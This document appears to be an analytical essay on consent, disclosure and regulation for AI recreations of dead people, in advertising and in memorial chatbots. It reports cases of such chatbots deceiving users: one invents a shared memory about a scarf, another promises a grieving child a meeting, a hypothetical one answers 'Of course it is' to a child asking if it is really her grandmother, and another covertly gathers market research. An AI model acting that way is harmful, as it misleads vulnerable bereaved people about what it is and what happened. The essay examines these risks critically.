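In February 2025 Greiffo tested how people respond when an advertisement states who gave permission. Americans and Brazilians watched a 30-second Levi's commercial in which a woman gets bored people in a living room dancing. The woman was a living performer, but participants read that she was a dead celebrity recreated with AI, and they imagined that she came from their own country. A notice shown for 20 seconds before the advertisement told half of them that the woman had agreed before her death, and the other half that her family had decided. Participants then rated how culturally and traditionally acceptable the consent was, from 1 to 7.

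| | The woman agreed while alive | Her family agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4.32 (56 people) | 3.61 (61 people) |
| Brazilians | 3.48 (49 people) | 3.88 (65 people) |

Americans clearly preferred the woman's own consent. Brazilians slightly preferred the family's, but that difference is small and could be chance. Greiffo had expected Brazilians to accept family consent more readily than Americans did, but found no reliable difference between the countries. All four averages are close to the middle of the scale, so participants weren't very enthusiastic about either kind of consent. Those who found the consent more acceptable also liked the advertisement more and, to a smaller degree, were more inclined to buy.

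The table includes only the 231 people who correctly remembered who had consented. It leaves out 21 who did not, 13 of them Brazilians who had read that the woman herself agreed. None of the Brazilians who read about the family's consent got it wrong. Perhaps some Brazilians assumed that permission for a dead person must come from relatives, in which case leaving them out could have distorted the comparison. The experiment also had no group that saw the advertisement without a notice, so it can't show whether mentioning consent is better than not mentioning it. AI had not made the commercial, and participants were only moderately convinced that it had.

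In *An Ethical Perspective on Necro-Advertising*, Boeuf and Darveau (2019) ran two experiments and found that using a dead celebrity made little-known brands seem less ethical, but not well-known ones. Consumers apparently trusted a big company to have obtained the estate's approval. The effect shrank when a little-known brand stated that it had a contract with the estate, so small advertisers have a commercial reason to disclose consent. A famous brand that never sought approval would benefit from unearned trust, which is a good reason for regulators to require proof from large companies as well.

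Viewers' sense of being deceived is a poor guide to whether they were. *Emotional Responses to Digital Resurrections* (Aboulnasr and Song, 2025) reports two survey studies of American consumers' reactions to AI recreations of dead celebrities. People who reacted with pleasant emotions perceived less deception, and those with unpleasant emotions perceived more, although the celebrity was artificial in every case. People who perceived more deception also tended to think less of the brand and to be less interested in buying. These correlations don't establish the direction of cause, and feeling deceived may have made people enjoy the advertisement less. Either way, the praise for Volkswagen's film does not show that viewers understood how it was made.

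Advertisers may also have a reason not to mention the death. *Posting from beyond the grave* reports three experiments on promotional messages from dead celebrities' social media accounts. Both fans and other people reacted badly when the death was on their minds. Over time, fans' attachment made them think less about the death, and they came to respond well to the promotions. A label such as "Elis Regina died in 1982" would remind viewers of something an advertiser might prefer them to forget, so voluntary labelling is unlikely to be enough.

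None of these experiments measured whether viewers believed that the dead person had liked the product, which is the belief the FTC's definition depends on. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group the Garbo advertisement and another group the same script read by an unknown actress.

### A ban, advance consent or a family's signature

A complete ban would be simple to enforce and would protect people like Garbo, who died before anyone could have warned them about AI recreations. It would also override the wishes of the few people who want to appear in advertisements after they die. A chef might ask her children to go on using her face to advertise the family restaurant, which seems to wrong no one if customers know she is dead.

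Requiring advance consent would stop SKF but let the chef's children carry on. The American participants in Greiffo's experiment preferred advance consent. In the earlier survey about Catherine, the young woman whose friends wanted to recreate her as an android, her own agreement raised acceptance far more than her parents' did. For people who have already died, the requirement would amount to a ban, because hardly any of them left instructions. Heirs would lose income, and Volkswagen could not have made its film. Maria Rita could still have sung with her mother's likeness in a concert or documentary that didn't advertise vans, if the family thought her mother would have liked that.

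Proxy consent with a label is closer to current practice, although many advertisers omit the label. New York requires a rights holder's consent to use a recognisable dead star in an advertisement but does not require a notice. A notice would correct viewers who mistook the likeness for old footage. However, the rights holder, who is usually the one being paid, would still be consenting for a dead person who never expressed an opinion on the matter.

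Consent given before death seems the right standard for using a dead person to sell products. A company that cannot use a dead star can hire a living one, who can try the product and turn the job down, whereas a documentary-maker who cannot use a recreation may lose the best way to convey a letter. Advertisements for the dead person's own films, records or books should be an exception, because the person chose to be associated with those. The consent standard should also apply to a memorial chatbot that recommends a brand during a conversation.

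Even advance consent has a limit. An actor can agree at 70 to appear in car commercials after his death, but he cannot have an opinion of a car designed ten years later. The script could show him driving it but should not have him praise it. His contract should name the kinds of product he accepts, set an end date and appoint someone who can withdraw him if the company is disgraced, as a living celebrity would withdraw. George Clooney told journalists at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026 that he would like to avoid being in a tampon commercial twenty years after his death. His heirs could ignore that remark, so he should put the wish in his will.

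Few legal systems require advance consent, so many advertisers will keep relying on heirs. They should at least ask the family for its reasons as well as its signature, and show it the finished script. The label should disclose the source of the opinion as well as the image. For the Garbo film, it could have read: "Greta Garbo died in 1990. This is an AI likeness, our writers wrote her lines, and her family agreed."

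## Who must agree to a memorial chatbot, and what must its users be told?

SKF made its Garbo film for strangers, but a memorial chatbot usually talks to someone who loved the dead person, and often to the person who built it. The data donor may have died before such programs existed, and the intended user may never have asked for one. A widow who has uploaded her husband's messages may learn nothing from a notice that the program is artificial.

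### Whose material, and who starts

HereAfter AI grew out of a chatbot that the journalist James Vlahos built to preserve his terminally ill father's stories, according to Spitale and Germani. Its customers record stories from their lives and attach photographs. When a daughter later asks about her father's schooldays, the software looks for a recording that fits. StoryFile does much the same with video. In both services, the person being recorded starts the process and decides what to include. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) points out that these systems feel interactive but only retrieve what somebody said.

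A mourner using Project December describes the dead person and supplies samples of their writing, and a language model then generates new replies in that person's style. The company You, Only Virtual sells similar programs, called "versonas", that can text or phone. These chatbots can be made without the dead person ever having known about them.

Project December was once subject to a supplier's rule on consent. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model powered the service, reportedly cut off its access for breaking safety guidelines, according to *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024). OpenAI's 2023 policy allowed a chatbot to simulate a real person only with that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody", so a label could replace consent. The policy exempted historical public figures. Project December suspended its service and came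 back with its own technology, which OpenAI's rule did not cover.

A family can build a chatbot of a dead relative without inventing any of its words. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes "Fredbot", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil created in memory of his father, Fred, who never agreed to it. The chatbot answers Fred's descendants only with exact quotations from his letters and other papers.

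Many mourners who talk to chatbots of the dead don't use a specialist memorial service. In *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), 26 people in China described talking to such chatbots, and 17 of them had used Doubao, a general-purpose AI assistant. They typed in memories and habits of speech and told it whom to imitate. Safeguards that apply only to specialist companies would not have covered them.

| | Who starts it | What goes in | What comes out |
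|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI and StoryFile | The data donor, while alive | Recordings made for the purpose | Those recordings |
| Fredbot | The family, after the death | Letters and other papers | Exact quotations |
| Project December | The mourner, after the death | A description and samples of writing | New text |
| A general assistant such as Doubao | The mourner, after the death | Whatever the mourner types or uploads | New text, sometimes spoken by a voice clone |

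### Three invented families

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, of the University of Cambridge, studied the risks of memorial chatbots by inventing three services and a family to use each one. They stress that existing technology and law would allow all three.

In the first story, Bianca, who is 35, misses her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She uploads Laura's texts and voice messages to an app called MaNana. She cannot afford the subscription of 50 euros a month, so she accepts a free version with advertisements. The chatbot copies Laura's accent and typing errors, and Bianca enjoys it until the free trial of the premium version ends. One evening, while she cooks carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the chatbot advises her to order a portion from a delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura and wants to say a proper goodbye, but the app lets users delete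 their own accounts, not the chatbots.

Laura died before such services were widely known, so she could not have given advance consent. Öhman and Floridi would forbid Bianca's chatbot for that reason. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unworkable, partly because companies could hardly verify a dead person's consent. They would have the company ask the user questions during set-up, such as whether she and the dead person ever discussed how that person wanted to be remembered. This is a weak safeguard, since a user who answered "no" could still continue. A company could at least refuse to continue when a user reports that the person objected. Dishonest users would get past the question, but it would stop some who had not thought about the dead person's wishes.

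They also want companies to retire chatbots in a dignified way when the person who supplied the data asks or after a long period without use. Their model is Google's policy of deleting accounts that have been inactive for at least two years.

The second story starts with careful advance consent. Anna is dying and trains a chatbot for her eight-year-old son, Sam, on an app called Paren't. She uploads messages and recordings, talks to the program and corrects its answers, and her husband, John, agrees to the plan. After her death, when Sam speaks of his mother in the past tense, the chatbot corrects him with "Mom will always be there for you." Later it starts to describe meeting him in person.

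A parent's consent to being recreated as a chatbot does not protect their child from its effects. Because nobody knows how such a chatbot affects a grieving child, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict these services to adults until researchers can recommend an age limit. They cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who found that children treat interactive toys as "alive enough" to befriend, and the psychologist Jesse Bering, whose research suggests that even very young children believe the mind can survive the body.

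An age limit makes more sense for chatbots that generate replies than for services that play recordings. Anna's chatbot confused Sam because it generated sentences she had never approved. Recordings of her telling him stories would not have included a promise to meet him unless she had made one herself. Companies could therefore keep children away from generated replies and still let them hear a parent's recordings. An age limit is harder to enforce on general assistants. One of Li and Lan's interviewees, who talked to a chatbot of a dead celebrity, was 17.

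In the third story, Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly creates a chatbot of himself with a service called Stay and prepays for 20 years. A few days after his funeral, his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, receive an e-mail inviting them to talk to it. Simon ignores the invitation and gets a barrage of reminders, some written by the chatbot. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first and then exhausting. When she asks the company to switch the chatbot off, it refuses, because its contract was with Henry.

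Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska draw a principle of mutual consent from this story. The data donor must agree to the chatbot, and each intended user must agree before the service contacts them. They would also forbid notifications outside the service's own site and give users a respectful way to leave, perhaps with a family ritual for deleting the chatbot.

Mutual consent resolves Simon's case, because he could say no once and hear nothing more. It only partly resolves Rebecca's, because she can stop talking to the chatbot, but her children may want to continue, and deleting it would take it from them too. Spitale and Germani would let the person's chosen heirs or estate change, pause or permanently retire a chatbot. That seems the best default for deletion, as long as any user can leave at once without asking the heirs.

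Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would also keep chatbots of the dead off social media and other public sites, except for historical public figures, so that nobody comes across a chatbot of a dead relative by accident. Morris and Brubaker report that Eugenia Kuyda released her chatbot of Roman Mazurenko to the public, and that his friends and family had mixed reactions. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom confirmed in 2024 that chatbots imitating dead people fall under the Online Safety Act when they operate on services where users share content, according to Kozlovski and colleagues. On those services, Ofcom can act on what a chatbot says, but not on whose data went into the underlying model.

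People who exchanged messages with the dead person may also have a claim to be asked. Spitale and Germani write that nobody should create such a chatbot without the permission of "every party implicated". Taken literally, that would rule out using almost any archive of messages. The man who built a chatbot of himself for the *Who are you?* experiment would have had to ask 2,949 people. A company could protect most correspondents by training only on the dead person's side of each conversation and letting the family remove passages about other people's private lives. One of Li and Lan's interviewees similarly left out what she considered private parts of her grandmother's life, citing an old saying that family shame should not be spread.

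### Speaking as the dead or about them

Morris and Brubaker list seven choices in designing a chatbot of a dead person: who creates it, whether it is put into use before or after the death, whether it speaks as the person or about them, how many versions exist, whether it changes over time, whether it has a body, and whether it represents a human or a pet.

Some researchers call a chatbot that speaks as the dead person a reincarnation, and one that speaks about the person a representation. A reincarnation of Jenny might write "I love tulips", while a representation would write that Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip. Designers can also mark the difference by using the past tense, giving the chatbot a separate name such as Fredbot, or not letting the program claim to be alive.

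A chatbot can stay fixed at the moment of death or evolve. One that parents commission of a dead child could remain a small child or grow up alongside the child's former classmates. An evolving chatbot moves further each year from the person who gave consent. A grandfather can approve a program that tells his war stories, but he can't judge what advice it will give twenty years later on a marriage he never knew about. Some families want that advice, and Morris and Brubaker count congratulations at a wedding among the possible benefits. The grandfather could settle this by stating whether the program may comment on events after his death.

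Designers might make one version for a man's wife and another for his colleagues, so that neither hears what he told the other. But a program may infer things he told nobody. Morris and Brubaker give the example of software that correctly infers from a man's messages that he was gay, which he had concealed all his life, and reveals it. His consent to the use of his messages would not obviously cover that inference.

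Spitale and Germani's taxonomy has nine parts: timing, consent, sources of data, interactivity, fidelity and disclosure, purpose, audience, ownership, and the program's autonomy. Like Morris and Brubaker's list, it covers timing and change over time. Morris and Brubaker concentrate on what a designer can build, and include whether the chatbot speaks as the dead person ("I") or about her ("she"), which the taxonomy leaves out. Spitale and Germani add matters that the dead person and the family might complain about, such as who owns the chatbot and what it is for. This lets them distinguish HereAfter AI, a legacy tool that its subjects agreed to, from Project December, which a mourner can start using without anyone's authorisation.

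They use the nine parts to describe an acceptable chatbot. The person planned it while alive, its users chose to take part, the heirs control it, and it is used for private remembrance, not to sell goods or promote a cause. It should also preserve and not reinvent, a function they call "archivistic rather than generative". That last condition would exclude nearly every chatbot that relies on a language model to write new sentences, including one that the dead person had approved in detail. Whether it is too strict depends partly on how generated replies affect the people who read them.

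### What bereaved users report

*Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports that people in Guangdong who were asked about memorial chatbots expected them to bring comfort above all after a sudden death. Researchers have since spoken to people who tried one.

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which Brubaker also worked on, compared Morris and Brubaker's two ways of speaking. The study recruited 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50, each of whom described one dead relative or friend. In a single Zoom session, they spent about 20 minutes with a first-person chatbot and 20 minutes with a third-person one, in varying order. A researcher with the camera off passed their messages to GPT-4, checked the replies and pasted them into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per reply. Participants knew the researcher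 was there.

Most participants preferred the first-person version, and one woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another thanked it for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. A third preferred the narrator because the first-person chatbot was "almost too real". Participants cared more about tone than about facts. One man felt that a greeting his stepfather would never have used spoiled the conversation, even though the chatbot had the stepfather's background right. A chatbot can therefore feel authentic while being wrong about the past, so a user's sense that "this is him" is poor evidence that the dead person would have said what the chatbot said.

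The third-person wording did little to keep participants at a distance. Several began calling the chatbot "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as speaking about that person. They were not necessarily deluded. One participant explained, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you,'" and people also talk to gravestones without expecting an answer. But the study offers little support to designers who hope that the third person will prevent attachment.

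Many participants worried about dependence, usually for someone else. One woman feared that her grieving brother "could get addicted" to looking for an explanation of the death. A single supervised session can't show whether such fears are justified.

Li and Lan's interviewees had more experience. All 26 had used a chatbot of a dead person for at least a month, and nine for at least a year. The researchers recruited them on social media sites where people discuss digital mourning, so the sample probably misses people who tried a chatbot and disliked it. In interviews lasting 40 minutes to an hour, most reported relief. One called the program "a crutch that can support me for a moment". Another had felt guilty for thinking, during her grandmother's illness, that death might be a mercy. Talking to the chatbot felt like forgiveness, although she added, "I know it is not real".

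The users themselves also did much to keep up the likeness. One told the program, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man blamed his uncle's age when the uncle's chatbot forgot things. Some users' own memories also changed. A woman whose father had been stern and stubborn said she was gradually forgetting those traits because she did not want him to be like that.

In the most troubling case, a woman showed the chatbot of her grandmother an old photograph. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't remember this and, although she knew she was using AI, began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up.

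An earlier study found shorter use. Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent and her colleagues interviewed 10 mourners. Five had talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, and the others had used chatbots in roles such as a friend. Most had stopped within a year and had used the chatbot to get through the worst period, according to an opinion article in Undark (2024). Use for a year or more, as among nine of Li and Lan's interviewees, is not in itself a sign of harm, since people visit graves for decades. It is more worrying if the chatbot replaces living company or the user can't stop, but none of these researchers measured either.

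None of the three studies followed a similar group of mourners without a chatbot, so they can't show how much of the comfort came from the chatbot rather than the passing of time. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement*, a systematic review of 30 articles, found reductions in grief and depressive symptoms. However, it covered online therapy, support groups, memorial sites and virtual reality as well as chatbots, so its findings do not establish that chatbots helped.

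In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'* (2022), Lindemann fears that such programs offer a false version of the bond that mourners normally keep with the dead. She discusses Stella, an invented granddaughter who talks to a chatbot of her grandmother every night and comes to trust it as if it were the real person. Lindemann proposes regulating these programs as medical devices, which would require makers to show that the programs are safe and effective. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska find this too restrictive. They also find it too narrow because it covers only chatbots meant to treat grief, and Bianca was no longer grieving when she signed up.

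Medical supervision suits some uses well. Scientific American reports that Robert Neimeyer, a therapist at the University of Memphis, sometimes asks a patient to imagine the dead person beside them, healed of the pain that person carried in life. A chatbot could make the exercise more vivid, and the therapist present would know that the kinder version was deliberate. The woman who was forgetting her father's sternness had nobody in that role.

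### What a notice can tell the person who built it

None of these users would have learned anything from a banner reading "You are talking to an AI." The banner still matters to people who didn't build the chatbot, such as Sam, or a grandchild who picks up a tablet and hears a familiar voice. Users who built the chatbot need other information.

The woman with the photograph needed to know where the scarf came from. A program that searches the dead person's messages before replying can show the user which messages it found, and it could mark a reply based on none of them as invented. Some invented details would still go unmarked, because a model can add them to a genuine source. In the deepfake experiments, about half of the viewers also still relied on a clip they knew to be false, despite warnings. It would be safer to stop a chatbot from describing shared events that appear nowhere in its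 material, even if that makes it less charming. This rule would remove the worst effect in Li and Lan's interviews and would restrict generated conversation less than Spitale and Germani's condition, which nearly bans it.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call for "meaningful transparency". Before the first conversation, the company should explain the known risks, as broadcasters warn viewers with photosensitive epilepsy, and make clear that the program is neither conscious nor alive. Psychologists and psychiatrists would help write the warnings, especially those for users with depression.

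Users should also learn in advance how the chatbot could end. Morris and Brubaker use "second death" for the grief of losing a digital memorial, which people felt when MySpace withdrew features that held messages to the dead. A chatbot may disappear because its maker fails, raises its price or stops supporting old software. A company could say what notice it will give and whether the family can keep the recordings and messages. HereAfter AI's recordings would keep most of their value outside the app, but a Project December personality would be harder to save.

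Reminders during a conversation that the chatbot is not the dead person can be unwelcome. One participant in Manning and colleagues' study felt uncomfortable when the chatbot introduced itself as a representative of his grandfather, as though a stranger were speaking for him. Li and Lan found that a chatbot's mistakes often served as reminders, because an illogical answer made users reconsider what they were talking to. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, so users may come to depend more on deliberate reminders.

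### The EU's notice and its exception

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users learn they are dealing with AI. The provider of a memorial chatbot is the company that supplies it. A widow who uploads her husband's messages for her own use has no such duty, but the company still does.

A company need not tell users that they are talking to an AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the context. The European Commission's guidelines leave memorial companies little room to argue that anyone who uploads a dead man's messages must know he isn't writing back. As with deep fakes, a company must consider everyone its system may foreseeably reach, so it can't rely on the exception if vulnerable people, such as children, may have access.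 The Commission accepts the exception for computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game, where no other human could be taking part. A memorial service open to the public reaches a more vulnerable audience and imitates a real person its users knew.

The notice must come by the first exchange. The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, or a vague word such as "assistant". One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users may become emotionally attached or are in distress, and gives AI companions as an example. The system must also disclose what it is when a user asks or seems confused. If a girl types "Grandma, is it really you?", a reply of "Of course it is, darling" would breach the duty as the Commission reads it. The Paren't chatbot's talk of meeting Sam probably would too.

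StoryFile and HereAfter AI may be able to argue that the article doesn't cover them. The Commission excludes AI search that retrieves information without generating or changing content, though it also treats a responsive exchange with a user as interaction. Users would lose little if the companies were exempt, because the voice and words are the dead person's own.

Kozlovski and colleagues doubt that a notice addresses the main danger, since a company can comply and still sell a product that prolongs someone's grief. They turn to Article 5 of the Act, which prohibits AI that causes significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Nobody has settled whether bereavement is such a situation. A widow could argue that it is, because few events change a person's social position more. She would also have to prove significant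 harm, which is difficult when the damage builds up over months of conversations that she started herself.

### Companion chatbot laws in America

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, which includes most memorial chatbots that generate replies. For adult users, the law as enacted in 2025 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. An adult who built the chatbot would know it was AI, so the company would probably not have to notify her. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and repeat this at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break.

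New York's companion law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and again every three hours, regardless of what the user already knows. For the builder of a memorial chatbot, New York's rule is therefore closer than California's to the Commission's reading of EU law.

Both states also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which may matter more to the bereaved than any label. A widow who types "I want to be with you" may mean that she misses her husband or that she intends to kill herself. A chatbot trained to answer as he would might reply that he wants to be with her too. A company should test how its chatbot responds to this sentence before selling the chatbot to mourners.

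Kozlovski and colleagues observe that the companion laws protect only the living user and do not address the dead person's rights. The replica statutes do not protect those rights either when a private chatbot only writes text. In both states, a mourner can therefore usually build such a chatbot without consent from the data donor or the family, and the company's duties begin when the user starts talking to it.

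### Advertising in a familiar voice

Bianca's carbonara advertisement is fiction, but NPR asked several companies about the idea for its August 2025 article *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive — and researchers say they're primed for monetization*. Alex Quinn, who runs StoryFile's parent company, rejected product endorsements by the dead: "Why the hell would I want my grandma to say anything that's not authentic?" But he was "absolutely interested" in other ways to earn money from advertisers, such as interrupting conversations with commercial breaks or having the avatar ask users which athletes they like and which jerseys might interest them.

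Quinn's commercial breaks would not make the dead person appear to say anything, and users would recognise them as advertisements. They might be tasteless, but a customer who had agreed to them would know what she was getting.

The questions about jerseys are worse, though less conspicuous. Suppose a man's late father used to ask him about football, and the avatar now does the same because a sportswear company is paying for the answers. The son would reply as he always had, without knowing he was taking part in market research. The rules on endorsements would hardly apply, because the avatar would not have recommended anything, and a notice that it was AI would not explain why it was asking. The father's agreement to an avatar for the family would not cover this either. A company that wants to use these conversations for advertising should ask the living user separately, in plain words, and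 not through the avatar.

James Hutson, an AI researcher at Lindenwood University, expects the public to get used to advertising through chatbots of the dead, as streaming subscribers got used to commercials. But Netflix subscribers who dislike the commercials can watch something else. A mourner who dislikes the advertisements may have to put up with them or lose the chatbot, and losing it could feel like a second death.

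How a company makes money affects how it treats its users. When NPR reported on HereAfter AI and Project December, they charged subscriptions or upfront fees. Advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, and a monthly subscription gives it a reason to keep mourners from leaving. A single payment for a limited number of conversations gives a company the least reason to encourage dependence, and would suit the people in Xygkou's study who wanted help only through the first months.

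The law has not settled who would be liable if a chatbot imitating a dead relative advertised a product. Jeffrey Rosenthal, a technology lawyer in Philadelphia, told NPR that it could be the software company, the advertising company or the owner of the intellectual property. The user has a contract only with the company that runs the chatbot. Legislators could make that company liable for everything its chatbot advertises and let it recover any damages from the others, so that bereaved families would not have to work out who was responsible.
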